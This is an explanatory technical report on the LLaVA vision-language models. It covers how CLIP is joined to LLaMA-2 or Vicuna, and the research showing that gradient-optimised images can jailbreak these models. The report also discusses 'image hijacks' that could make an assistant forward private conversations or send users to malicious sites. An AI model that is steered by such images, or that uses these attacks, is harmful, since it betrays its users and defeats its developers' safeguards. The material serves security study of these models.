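# LLaVA and the security of open vision-language models: how joining CLIP to LLaMA-2 lets images steer the output

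## What is LLaVA, and what does it mean to attack it?

LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant) is a family of AI models that write answers to users' questions about images. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Microsoft Research and Columbia University released the first version in April 2023. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023) describes how they joined two existing networks: CLIP, an image network from OpenAI, and Vicuna, an open chatbot. A small layer between them converts CLIP's output into input for Vicuna. A later version replaced Vicuna with LLaMA-2-Chat, a chatbot that Meta had trained extensively to refuse harmful requests.

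LLaVA is a vision-language model, which means it takes images and text as input and writes text. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute small changes to an ordinary photograph that make the model write what the attacker wants. The version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-Chat became a standard subject for experiments on these attacks.

### Tokens, weights and gradients

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. LLaMA-2 has a fixed vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in all later calculations. Tokens with related uses tend to have similar embeddings. The model multiplies and adds these lists using numbers called weights, or parameters, and "13B" in a model's name means it has 13 billion of them. The model then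 outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next.

Training sets the model's weights by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the output the trainer wants. For a language model, the loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next in the training text. The gradient of the loss shows whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then computes a new gradient and repeats.

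The same calculation works for any number that feeds into the loss, including the pixel values of an input image. A person who has the weights can therefore hold them fixed and adjust the image instead.

### What CLIP learned

CLIP stands for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. Radford, Kim and colleagues described it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They collected 400 million images with accompanying text from public internet sources, using 500,000 search queries to cover a wide range of subjects. They then trained two networks together, one for images and one for text, that turn their inputs into embeddings of the same length.

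CLIP was trained to match images with their captions. A batch of N images and their N captions has N × N possible pairings, of which N are correct. Training raised the similarity (the cosine of the angle) between the two embeddings in each correct pair and lowered it in the N² − N incorrect ones. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so every image had to be closer to its own caption than to 32,767 others. The team first tried training the network to predict the exact words of each caption, but found this slow. Predicting the words without their order was three times as efficient, and matching whole captions to images was four times as efficient as that.

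As a result, pictures and sentences share one embedding space. A photograph of a dog lands near the sentence "a photo of a dog", although no one gave the network a list of categories that included "dog". The image network's output follows the distinctions people make when they write about pictures, which makes it convenient to connect to a language model. LLaVA uses only CLIP's image network, in the ViT-L/14 size, as its vision encoder. OpenAI published the encoder's weights. Training did little to prepare it for tampering, because the only alteration Radford and colleagues applied to their images was a random square crop.

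### LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-2-Chat

Meta released LLaMA-2 in July 2023 as a base model and a chat model. The base model learned to predict the next token from 2 trillion tokens of public text. It continues whatever text it receives, and Meta did not train it to refuse requests. The chat model, LLaMA-2-Chat, is the base model further trained to act as an assistant.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes that further training in unusual detail. In the first stage, supervised tuning, human annotators wrote 27,540 prompts with good answers, and the model learned to imitate the answers. The second stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators wrote a prompt, read two answers from the model and marked the better one. Meta gathered more than a million of these comparisons and used them to train two reward models, networks that score answers, one for helpfulness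 and the other for safety. It then tuned the chat model over repeated rounds to give answers that scored highly.

For the safety half, annotators wrote prompts that they expected to draw out harmful replies. More than 350 people also took part in red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults before others do. Over several rounds, the number of prompts per person per hour that produced a violation fell from 1.8 to 0.45 on the 7-billion-parameter model. Meta held back a 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had enough time to red-team that model.

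The effect was large by Meta's own measures. On ToxiGen, a test of hateful and toxic language, the 13-billion-parameter base model produced toxic text in 26.1% of cases and the Chat version in none. Human raters judging replies to about 2,000 adversarial prompts found fewer violations from LLaMA-2-Chat than from Vicuna. Touvron and colleagues caution that the raters applied content standards likely to favour Meta's model, so the comparison with Vicuna deserves less weight than the one between the base and Chat models.

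All of this concerned text, because LLaMA-2 cannot take images as input. The annotators' attacks included role play, false premises, misspelling and languages other than English, but none used an image.

### Three versions of LLaVA

The first LLaVA used Vicuna, a language model from LMSYS, a group with members at several universities. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the group made the model by fine-tuning Meta's original LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost around $300. LMSYS wrote in the announcement that Vicuna "has not been sufficiently optimized to guarantee safety".

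The second version of LLaVA starts from LLaMA-2-Chat instead of Vicuna. The LLaVA project's release note (2023) calls it a "technical preview" and is dated 18 July, the day Meta published LLaMA-2. The LLaVA release log lists LLaMA-2 support under the following day. The preview scored about the same as its predecessor on the project's own test of visual conversation. The *LLaVA GPTQ Model Card*, which came with a compressed copy of the model, lists the training data as 558,000 images with captions, then 80,000 examples of instructions and answers about images. The rest of this report calls the second version LLaVA-LLaMA-2.

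The next main version after the preview, LLaVA-1.5, went back to Vicuna. The copy of the release log in the InternVL documentation dates it to 5 October 2023. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced LLaVA-1.5, compared several language models, including LLaMA-2-Chat, on tests of visual and language ability and found that Vicuna v1.5 gave the best overall results. The comparison did not measure whether the models refused harmful requests.

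LMSYS made Vicuna v1.5 by supervised fine-tuning of LLaMA-2 on around 125,000 shared ChatGPT conversations, according to the model card for *vicuna 7b v1.5*. "CLIP plus LLaMA-2" can therefore describe either LLaVA-LLaMA-2 or LLaVA-1.5, and writers who use the LLaMA-2 label don't always make clear which they mean.

| Version | Date | Language model | How that model became an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
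| LLaVA (original) | April 2023 | Vicuna, from the first LLaMA | Supervised tuning on about 70,000 shared conversations |
| LLaVA-LLaMA-2 | July 2023 | LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | Written examples, then RLHF for helpfulness and safety |
| LLaVA-1.5 | October 2023 | Vicuna v1.5, from LLaMA-2 | Supervised tuning on about 125,000 shared conversations |

LLaVA-LLaMA-2 and LLaVA-1.5 both descend from LLaMA-2, but only LLaVA-LLaMA-2 inherits Meta's safety tuning. This difference matters when interpreting a jailbreak, an input that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Any tendency LLaVA-1.5 has to refuse presumably comes from ChatGPT's refusals in the conversations that Vicuna learned to imitate. An attack that gets harmful text out of LLaVA-1.5 is therefore weaker evidence against RLHF than the same attack on LLaVA-LLaMA-2. LLaVA-1.5 has stayed in use long after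 newer models overtook it, and its model card showed about 13,000 downloads a month in August 2026.

Even LLaVA-LLaMA-2 differs somewhat from the chatbot that Meta tested. The last stage of LLaVA's training changes the weights of both the language model and the connecting layer, using examples that teach the model to talk about pictures. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) gave the model harmful requests together with an unaltered photograph of the Eiffel Tower, and it complied with 4% of them. They suspect that LLaVA's fine-tuning undid some of the safety training. If so, later jailbreak results are mainly evidence about the combined model, and only indirectly about LLaMA-2-Chat.

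### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is one whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make a model behave in a chosen way. The attacker usually starts with an ordinary picture. Each pixel's colour values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the attacker adjusts them by following the gradient of a loss that is low when the model writes the wanted text.

Researchers normally limit how far the numbers may move. The limit is the perturbation budget, with the symbol ε (epsilon), and they write it as a fraction of 255. With x for the original image and x̂ for the altered one, the condition is

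‖x̂ − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

where the bars with the ∞ sign mean the largest change to any single value. At ε = 8/255, a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The budget says nothing about how many pixels change, and an attack may change all of them. It serves as a rough stand-in for whether a person would notice, and a generous budget can leave visible noise.

Bailey and colleagues also tested attacks that could change anything inside a square patch but nothing outside it. This limit fits a situation where someone controls one picture on a web page and the model reads a screenshot of the whole page. They also tested images with no limit on the changes.

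How the attacker finds the changes depends on their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute the gradient from the output back to the pixels. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters are public, has white-box access to it. They may still have only black-box access to the product they want to attack, and must then hope that an image made using the open model also works on that product.

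### Two kinds of attacker

It is easy to run together two situations that have little in common apart from the mathematics.

In one kind of attack, the attacker is the user, who wants an answer that the model would refuse and supplies an image that gets past the refusal. The user controls the whole input, both image and question, and doesn't need to make the image look innocent because nobody else will see it. The victim is the developer, whose restrictions no longer hold.

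In the other, the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. Bailey and colleagues imagine a personal assistant that runs on a vision-language model, can read its owner's private data, browses the web and sends email. The attacker places an image where the assistant will come across it. The image might make the assistant direct its owner to a malicious website, forward the conversation to a stranger or repeat a false claim as fact. This attack is harder because the image should look normal to the owner, and the attacker may control only part of what the model sees. The attacker also can't know what the owner will ask, so the image has to produce the same behaviour across many different questions. Bailey and colleagues call such images "image hijacks".

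The assistant in their account is hypothetical, and LLaVA by itself only writes text. The danger comes from other software that acts on the text, for example by treating a line in the right format as an instruction to send a message. An attacker who controls LLaVA's text then also controls what that software does.

Safety training applies more directly to a user's jailbreak than to a planted image. Meta trained LLaMA-2-Chat to recognise harmful requests, and a jailbreak contains one. But the victim of a planted image has asked something harmless, such as a question about a holiday photograph, so there may be nothing in the request to refuse. A model that is excellent at refusing harmful requests could still be quite exposed to planted images.

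### Why researchers chose LLaVA

Bailey and colleagues say they chose LLaVA-LLaMA-2 because its performance was among the best for such models at the time and because its language model had been through RLHF. The second condition was hard to meet in 2023. Touvron and colleagues describe a field split between openly released base models and closed products such as ChatGPT, whose makers had tuned them heavily to human preferences but had not released the weights. LLaMA-2-Chat combined public weights with serious safety training. A study of jailbreaks needs the weights to compute the image, and it needs the safety training so that a successful attack shows the image can overcome it. A successful attack on Vicuna would have shown much less, because its maker, LMSYS, had disclaimed its safety.

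The LLaVA team also published its code and training data so that others could repeat or vary the training. The LLaVA-LLaMA-2 files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, total 26.1 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop's disk even if running the model takes a larger machine.

The design is also simple enough to reason about. In their LLaVA-1.5 paper, Liu and colleagues call LLaVA "perhaps the simplest architecture" for a model of its type. The file sizes support this description, since the layer that connects the vision encoder to the language model takes up 10.5 megabytes of those 26.1 gigabytes.

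## How does LLaVA turn an image into input for the language model?

LLaVA-LLaMA-2 turns an image into 256 vectors and places them among the vectors for the user's words. The language model then processes the whole sequence as it would process text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes modern vision-language models as a visual encoder, a language model and some mechanism that joins them. In LLaVA, that mechanism is a single matrix.

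### From pixels to patches

The software first fits the picture to the size CLIP takes as input. Under the settings in Hugging Face's *clip-vit-large-patch14 / preprocessor_config.json*, a copy of OpenAI's file, it scales the picture to 224 pixels on its shorter side, then keeps the central 224 × 224 square and discards the rest. LLaVA-1.5 avoids this loss by padding the picture with a plain border to make it square before resizing.

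Each pixel in the square has a red, a green and a blue value, so the square holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The software divides each number by 255, subtracts a fixed average for that colour and divides by a fixed standard deviation. For red, the average is about 0.4815 and the standard deviation about 0.2686. A red value of 120 becomes (120/255 − 0.4815) / 0.2686, or about −0.04, and a red value of 128 becomes about 0.08. This step, called normalisation, puts the numbers in the same range as the numbers CLIP was trained on.

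CLIP ViT-L/14 then divides the square into patches 14 pixels on a side, hence the 14 in its name. This gives a 16 × 16 grid of 256 patches. Each patch contains 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, which a trained matrix converts into a vector of 1,024 numbers.

A patch vector doesn't show where the patch was in the image, so CLIP adds a trained position vector to each one. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the type of encoder CLIP uses, reports that a smaller encoder classified 61.4% of test images correctly without position vectors and 64.2% with them. The modest gap suggests that an encoder can recognise a good deal without knowing how the patches were arranged. Numbering the patches in a single sequence worked as well as giving each one a row and a column.

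CLIP also adds one vector, called the class token, to summarize the whole picture, bringing the total to 257.

### Inside CLIP

The 257 vectors pass through 24 layers. Each layer begins with attention, which adds to each vector a weighted mixture of information from all the others. The layer computes the weights from the vectors themselves, 16 times in parallel with different trained parameters. A small network then processes each vector separately. After a few layers, a vector that at first represented only a patch of brown fur can also carry information about the ear and the lead elsewhere in the picture. The encoder has about 300 million parameters.

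When OpenAI trained CLIP to match pictures with captions, only the class token was compared with the caption embeddings. A final matrix reduced it from 1,024 numbers to 768, the length of those embeddings. LLaVA uses the patch vectors from the 23rd layer, the second-to-last, and leaves out both the class token and the matrix. EasyDeL, an independent implementation of LLaVA, makes the same selection in two lines of code. One picks the layer, and the other drops the first vector, which is the class token, leaving 256 patch vectors.

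Liu and colleagues chose CLIP's next-to-last layer by experiment. On ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, LLaVA scored 90.92% with vectors from that layer and 89.96% with vectors from the last. They suggest that the last layer concentrates on global, abstract properties of an image, while the layer before it keeps more local detail. Another possible explanation is that CLIP wasn't trained to make the last layer's output patch vectors useful, because the caption-matching loss used only the class token from that layer.

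The evidence for using the next-to-last layer is thin. The 0.96-point gap on ScienceQA amounts to about 41 of 4,241 test questions, and many ScienceQA questions have no picture. In *Multi-Layer Visual Feature Fusion in Multimodal LLMs*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that designers of such models often choose layers arbitrarily and get worse results because of it. Configuration files for later versions of LLaVA still specify the next-to-last layer.

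CLIP's last matrix maps images into the embedding space they share with captions, but LLaVA takes its 256 patch vectors from before that step. These vectors therefore can't yet be meaningfully compared with sentences by distance. They aren't in LLaMA-2's embedding space either, so LLaVA has to learn to translate them into it.

### The connector

The translation is one matrix multiplication. If X is the image and g is CLIP up to the chosen layer, then

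Z = g(X) and H = W · Z,

where Z holds the 256 patch vectors as columns, W is the trained matrix and the columns of H are the visual tokens.

CLIP's vectors have 1,024 numbers and LLaMA-2-13B's word vectors have 5,120, according to a configuration file on Hugging Face for a related model. W therefore has 5,120 rows and 1,024 columns, or 5,242,880 weights. At two bytes each, these weights make up the 10.5 megabytes of the connector file. The language model has roughly 2,500 times as many weights.

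Each of the 5,120 numbers in a visual token is a weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers in one patch vector. LLaVA applies the same weight matrix W to each of the 256 patches separately, so their number and order stay the same. Some other models use connectors that compress the image into fewer vectors or feed it into the language model at several depths.

W also works only with the image encoder and language model it was trained with. LLaVA's *Model Zoo*, the project's list of downloadable models, offers separate connectors for different language models and image sizes, and warns that performance will be "very poor" if a developer uses one with a different encoder or language model. Two language models can have word vectors of the same length and still use the 5,120 positions for quite different things.

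### Placing the image in the prompt

The prompt text contains a placeholder that marks where the image belongs. According to Hugging Face's *LLaVa* (2023), the documentation for a widely used implementation, the software repeats the placeholder once for each visual token, looks up the embeddings of the ordinary words, and then puts the visual tokens in the placeholders' positions. The language model receives one sequence of vectors, each 5,120 numbers long.

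During training, Liu and colleagues randomly placed the image before or after the first question. Later questions in the same conversation don't need another copy of the image because its visual tokens remain in the sequence. These tokens count toward LLaMA-2's limit of 4,096 positions, and a larger image uses a noticeable share of that limit.

| Stage | 224 × 224 image | 336 × 336 image |
|---|---|---|
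| Colour values | 150,528 | 338,688 |
| Patches | 16 × 16 = 256 | 24 × 24 = 576 |
| Vectors inside CLIP, with the class token | 257, each of 1,024 numbers | 577, each of 1,024 numbers |
| Visual tokens for a 13B model | 256, each of 5,120 numbers | 576, each of 5,120 numbers |
| Share of LLaMA-2's 4,096 positions | 6% | 14% |

LLaVA-LLaMA-2 works at the smaller size and LLaVA-1.5 at the larger.

From here on LLaVA is an ordinary language model. The sequence passes through LLaMA-2's 40 layers, in which each position can draw on every earlier position, including the visual tokens. For an image X, an instruction Q and an answer A made of the tokens a₁ to a_L, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

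p(A | X, Q) = p(a₁ | X, Q) × p(a₂ | X, Q, a₁) × … × p(a_L | X, Q, a₁, …, a_{L−1}).

If an answer is three tokens long and the model gives those tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Every factor depends on the image, so the image affects the last word of an answer as directly as the first. The training loss is the negative logarithm of this product. It counts only the tokens of the answer and the marker that ends it, since the model doesn't need to predict the user's question.

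### Two stages of training

A new connector starts with random weights, so its output means nothing to the language model. Liu and colleagues therefore train only the connector's weights, W, in the first stage. CLIP and the language model stay frozen, meaning their weights do not change.

The data for the first stage came from CC3M, a public collection of captioned web images. Liu and colleagues filtered it to 595,000 image-caption pairs using the noun phrases in the captions. They ignored phrases that occurred fewer than three times and took at most 100 captions for any very common phrase, to keep rare subjects in the data without letting common ones dominate. Each pair became a one-question conversation. The model was given a request, drawn at random from a short list, to describe the image briefly, and the correct answer was the original caption. Only W was trained, so the loss could fall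 only if W produced visual tokens that made the frozen language model more likely to write the correct caption.

The second stage continues to train W and also trains the language model, while CLIP stays frozen. Training makes three passes over 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images. The learning rate is one hundredth of the first stage's, which makes sense because the language model already works and could lose abilities if its weights changed too much.

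Both training stages improve LLaVA's results. Without the first, accuracy on ScienceQA fell from 90.92% to 85.81%. To test the second, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare LLaVA's answers to 90 questions about 30 photographs with reference answers. LLaVA scored 85.1% of the reference score with instruction training and 21.5% without it. GPT-4 wrote the training examples and the reference answers and also marked the results, so the 85.1% is probably too high, but the gap of more than 60 points is too large for that to explain.

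LLaVA-LLaMA-2 was trained in the same two stages with less data, and according to the *Model Zoo* it made only one pass over the 80,000 instruction examples. That is about a sixth of the 474,000 examples, counting repeats, that the original LLaVA went through in its second stage. If Bailey and colleagues are right to suspect that this training weakened LLaMA-2-Chat's refusals, a fairly small amount of training was enough to weaken them.

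According to the LLaVA project's card for a LLaMA-2-13B-Chat connector, the 558,000 first-stage images came from three public collections, and the image-captioning model BLIP generated their captions.

### How GPT-4 wrote the examples

In early 2023 few collections of conversations about images existed, and paying people to write more would have been slow. Liu and colleagues instead had a text-only version of GPT-4 write the conversations. In place of each image, they gave it a handful of captions and a list of the objects in the picture, with four numbers giving the corners of a box around each object. The captions and lists came from COCO, a public set of annotated photographs.

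LLaVA's developers told GPT-4 to write as though it were looking at the picture and to ask only questions with definite answers. They also gave it a few hand-written examples to follow. GPT-4 produced 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 examples that call for longer reasoning.

In one published example, the captions mention people packing luggage into an SUV in an underground garage, and the bounding boxes mark three people, two backpacks, two suitcases, a bicycle and some cars. From these, GPT-4 wrote a fluent description that puts one backpack "near the left rear wheel". Neither the captions nor the boxes include a wheel. GPT-4 presumably added this detail based on the backpack's coordinates, and LLaVA then learned to produce that sentence when given the photograph. In the LLaVA-1.5 paper, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions may contain a small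 amount of invented content.

### What LLaVA-1.5 changed

The original LLaVA was good at conversation but did poorly on tests that require one-word answers. It also tended to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions, because its training data had few such questions. LLaVA-1.5 has the same overall design, with three kinds of changes.

The connector gained a second layer. With W₁ and W₂ as two trained matrices and σ as a simple curved function applied to each number between them, the new connector computes

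H = W₂ · σ(W₁ · Z).

For a 13B model this comes to about 31.5 million weights, six times as many as before. Without the curved function between them, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix.

The encoder became the 336-pixel version of CLIP ViT-L/14, which OpenAI had made by training the 224-pixel version for one more pass over the data at the higher resolution. The patches are still 14 pixels wide, so the number of visual tokens rises to 576.

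The instruction data grew to 665,000 examples, including the 158,000 from GPT-4, about 40,000 text-only conversations shared by ChatGPT users, and a large set of questions from academic datasets. The academic questions cover general knowledge, text in the image and marked regions of the image. For questions that required a short answer, Liu and colleagues added an instruction to answer "using a single word or phrase". This let the model learn to answer briefly when asked without shortening all its answers.

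They added the changes one at a time and tested the model on three benchmarks after each. GQA measures the percentage of correct short answers about images. MME scores yes-or-no questions about what an image contains. MM-Vet uses GPT-4 to score longer answers out of 100.

| Model after each step | GQA | MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA, 7B | not reported | 809.6 | 25.5 |
| + general image questions (VQA-v2) | 47.0 | 1197.0 | 27.7 |
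| + instruction on answer length | 46.8 | 1323.8 | 26.3 |
| + two-layer connector | 47.3 | 1355.2 | 27.8 |
| + questions on knowledge and on text in images | 50.0 | 1377.6 | 29.6 |
| + questions on image regions | 50.3 | 1426.5 | 30.8 |
| + 336-pixel images | 51.4 | 1450.0 | 30.3 |
| + GQA's own training questions | 62.0 | 1469.2 | 30.7 |
| + shared ChatGPT conversations | 62.0 | 1510.7 | 31.1 |
| + 13B language model | 63.3 | 1531.3 | 36.1 |

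The first two steps, which changed the questions in the training data but not the network, account for 514 of the 722 points gained on MME. The two-layer connector added 31. Higher resolution improved the GQA and MME scores but slightly lowered the MM-Vet score, and the larger language model produced almost half of the total gain on MM-Vet. The gain of more than ten points on GQA should count for less because it came from training on GQA's own images. Each step's gain also depends on the order of the steps, so the two-layer connector might have added more or less at another point.

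Judging by these figures, the simple matrix in LLaVA-LLaMA-2 did not limit the model much. It already passed on enough information for the language model to use, and LLaVA mainly needed more training in answering questions.

### The cost of training

Training the original LLaVA on eight Nvidia A100 data-centre processors took up to 4 hours for the first stage and 10 for the second. LLaVA-1.5 took about 6 hours and 20 hours on the same equipment, mainly because larger images produce longer sequences. Its total was about 26 hours, or 208 processor-hours.

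The figure is this low because OpenAI and Meta had already done the most compute-intensive training. According to Radford and colleagues, OpenAI's largest CLIP encoder of this type took 12 days on 256 older-model processors, or about 74,000 processor-hours, and Meta's training of LLaMA-2 added to that. Liu and colleagues could have used even less compute, since LLaVA-1.5 kept more than 98% of its performance when they trained it on a random half of its data mixture.

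### Splitting larger images into tiles

At 336 pixels, the small print on a photographed page is unreadable, and no open version of CLIP accepted anything larger. Other developers had stretched CLIP's position vectors to cover a bigger grid, but the encoder then usually needed further training on a large collection of captioned images. To avoid this training, Liu and colleagues tried a variant called LLaVA-1.5-HD, which cuts the picture into tiles that CLIP can already handle.

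The variant uses the 224-pixel encoder. The software picks a grid of up to six tiles that suits the picture's shape and preserves its detail without wasting space, then resizes and pads the picture to fit. CLIP processes each tile as a separate image. The software joins the resulting patch vectors into one large grid, removes those that cover only padding, and adds a special vector at the end of each row. These row endings are necessary because the grid's shape now varies, and a flat list of vectors would not show where each row ends.

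CLIP processes each tile separately, so patches in different tiles can't exchange information at that stage. If a face crosses a tile boundary, only the language model can relate its two halves. To compensate, the software also shrinks the whole picture to 224 × 224, runs it through CLIP and adds the result to the sequence. On a 7B model, this overview raised the MM-Vet score from 31.9 to 35.1 and the MME score from 1425.8 to 1497.5.

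Splitting an image into tiles makes the prompt longer. A 448 × 448 pixel image is split into four tiles, which produce 1,024 visual tokens, and the overview adds 256. The largest grid, at 672 × 448, produces 1,792 tokens including the overview, before adding row endings and removing padding. That is 44% of the positions LLaMA-2 can handle.

In return, the 13B model's MM-Vet score rose from 36.1 to 39.4, although its MME score fell from 1531.3 to 1500.1. Liu and colleagues also found that the model hallucinated fewer details at higher resolution. They suspect that it learns to hallucinate when training descriptions mention details too small for the encoder to resolve. If so, GPT-4's errors are only part of the problem, because accurate descriptions can also lead to hallucination.

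Tiling became standard in the LLaVA family. A configuration file on Hugging Face for the next version lists grids of up to 672 × 672 pixels, built from 336-pixel tiles, and four tiles produce 2,304 visual tokens. A later LLaVA model no longer kept the encoder frozen, and its file on Hugging Face lists CLIP among the parts that training changes. The general plan has also spread beyond LLaVA. PyTorch's *torchtune.models.llama4.llama4 vision encoder* shows that Meta's Llama 4 also divides images into tiles, runs them through a CLIP-type encoder and uses a small network to convert the output into embeddings for the language model.

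## Which design choices let an image steer the text?

A model that answers questions about pictures has to let the picture affect the answer, and an attacker can use that influence to choose the answer. Researchers have pointed to four features of LLaVA's design: pixel values vary almost continuously, visual tokens share a sequence with the user's instructions, the language model learned its refusals from text alone, and the vision encoder is a frozen public component that many other models also use. The evidence is strongest for the first. The other three can make an attack easier or extend it to other models, but researchers have also steered models that lack one or more of them.

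### Small steps in pixels, large steps in words

The usual argument starts by comparing the number of possible images with the number of possible texts. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* for MiniGPT-4, an open vision-language model that converts a 224 × 224 image into 32 visual tokens. Such an image has 150,528 colour values, each with 256 possible levels, so there are about 10^362,507 possible images. There are 10^128 possible texts of 32 words from a dictionary of 10,000.

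The number of possible images proves little by itself. Even 10^128 texts are too many to search, and a text of about 90,600 words, the length of a novel, has as many possible versions as the image. Most possible images are coloured static. The count doesn't show how many would produce the text an attacker wants, and the attacker still needs a way to find one.

For images, the gradient supplies it. Let g₁, g₂ and so on be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to each colour value, and δ₁, δ₂ and so on the changes to those values. When the changes are small, the loss changes by about

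g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_nδ_n, with n = 150,528.

If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker does best to move every value by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the loss. The loss then falls by about

ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_n|).

Image size matters because the formula has a term for each of the image's 150,528 values, and these terms add up even if each one is tiny. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, trace this explanation to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who proposed it for image classifiers in 2015. The formula holds only close to the starting image, so in practice attackers take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one, a procedure called projected gradient descent (PGD).

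An attacker can't change a word in small steps. They can compute the gradient for the embedding of "dog", but a short move in the best direction ends at a point that doesn't match any token. The nearest real token may be so far away that the gradient no longer predicts its effect, so the attacker has to try substitutions and check them. Pixel values in a saved file are also whole numbers, but going from 120 to 121 changes the value by only 1/255 of the range.

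Qi and colleagues compared the computation needed for image and text attacks on MiniGPT-4. They replaced the model's 32 visual tokens with 32 text tokens and optimised those for the same loss, with the same number of steps. The text attack took about 12 times as much computation.

They also compare the image attack to prompt tuning, in which a developer keeps a language model's weights fixed and optimises the vectors at its input. Prompt tuning can adapt a model to a new task about as well as retraining it. An adversarial image also works by changing input vectors, but the attacker optimises the image's pixels, so the attack can only use vectors that the encoder and connector produce from some picture.

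### Text attacks and image attacks compared

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried both kinds of attack in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*. In the text experiments, they took harmless conversations from a public dataset and tried to make the model reply with a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The attack could add 30 tokens to the user's message but couldn't change the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which always came last.

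Researchers tested two automated methods for choosing the added tokens, ARCA and GBDA. When the tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded in 84% of cases on GPT-2, an older model with no safety training, in 61% on LLaMA and in 8% on Vicuna. When the tokens came before the question, ARCA's success rates were 67%, 2% and 6%, respectively. GBDA's success rate never exceeded 16%.

Vicuna's low figures could mean that it resisted the attacks or that the attacks were weak. To find out, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with a known solution. For instance, GPT-2 nearly always writes "Obama" after "Barack", but putting "The first name [" before "Barack" makes a closing bracket likely. They found such rare continuations by trying up to a million preceding texts for each prompt. They then tested whether each attack could find any text that produced the same continuation.

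The team found these cases by brute force, so every one of them can be solved. ARCA solved 11.1% of them and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens to work with, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. The failure of such attacks against Vicuna was therefore poor evidence that Vicuna was safe.

The image attack started from random noise and ran PGD for up to 500 steps, with no meaningful limit on how much the image could change. PGD adjusted the image to make the reply begin with a chosen toxic phrase. Controlling the beginning is usually enough, because a model that has started a harmful reply tends to continue it. The attack succeeded every time on every model tested, whatever the user asked.

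Carlini and colleagues also measured how far each image had moved from its starting point. They used the ℓ₂ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_n²).

| Model | Success rate | Mean ℓ₂ distortion |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (original, with Vicuna) | 100% | 0.86 ± 0.17 |
| MiniGPT-4, instruction-tuned | 100% | 2.51 ± 1.45 |
| MiniGPT-4, RLHF | 100% | 2.71 ± 2.12 |
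| LLaMA-Adapter | 100% | 3.91 ± 0.36 |

LLaVA needed by far the smallest change. The paper's text describes it as ten times more vulnerable than the others, but the figures in its table give a factor of about 3 to 4.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.86 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image changes each value by about 0.002, or half a step on a 255-step scale. Saving the image as an ordinary file could round away some of this change, so the distance is more useful for comparing models than for judging a practical attack.

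The paper does not establish why LLaVA is more sensitive than MiniGPT-4. MiniGPT-4 has a larger image encoder from a different project and a different connector. Its developers also kept its language model, Vicuna, frozen, whereas LLaVA's developers retrained theirs. Any one of these differences, or a combination of them, could explain the gap.

MiniGPT-4, which uses Vicuna as its language model, allows a cleaner comparison between text and image attacks. An image takes up 32 positions in the model's input, close to the 30 tokens that the text attacks could use, so the image attack's advantage can't come from taking up more room in the prompt.

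Text is not necessarily safe either. Since some input vectors make these models produce harmful text, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better search methods would find words with a similar effect. Qi and colleagues note that Zou and colleagues soon published optimised text that jailbreaks a broad range of safety-trained models. Continuous pixels give an attacker a large advantage because they make the search reliable and reduce the compute it needs, but a search that needs more compute can also succeed.

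### Instructions and images in one sequence

LLaVA combines visual tokens and words in one sequence, and nothing in that sequence marks the words as instructions and the picture as only information. Some models add special tokens to show where the image begins and ends, but these tokens don't limit how the image can affect the output.

Training encourages the language model to rely on the picture. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, observed this in a model that reads image patches without an encoder. Visual tokens received 0.217 of the attention at the model's twelfth layer early in training, and 0.645 after its handling of images suddenly improved. The later figure was close to that of a comparable model with an encoder. A model has to use its visual tokens to describe pictures, but using them also exposes it to adversarial images.

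The attack also works on models that keep the image out of the text sequence, so the shared sequence isn't essential to it. LLaMA-Adapter adds visual information inside the language model, through trained vectors at its internal layers. Carlini and colleagues succeeded against it every time, though with the largest distortion of the group. OpenFlamingo uses separate attention layers to read the image. Fox and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schlarmann and Hein (2023) took full control of OpenFlamingo's captions by changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range.

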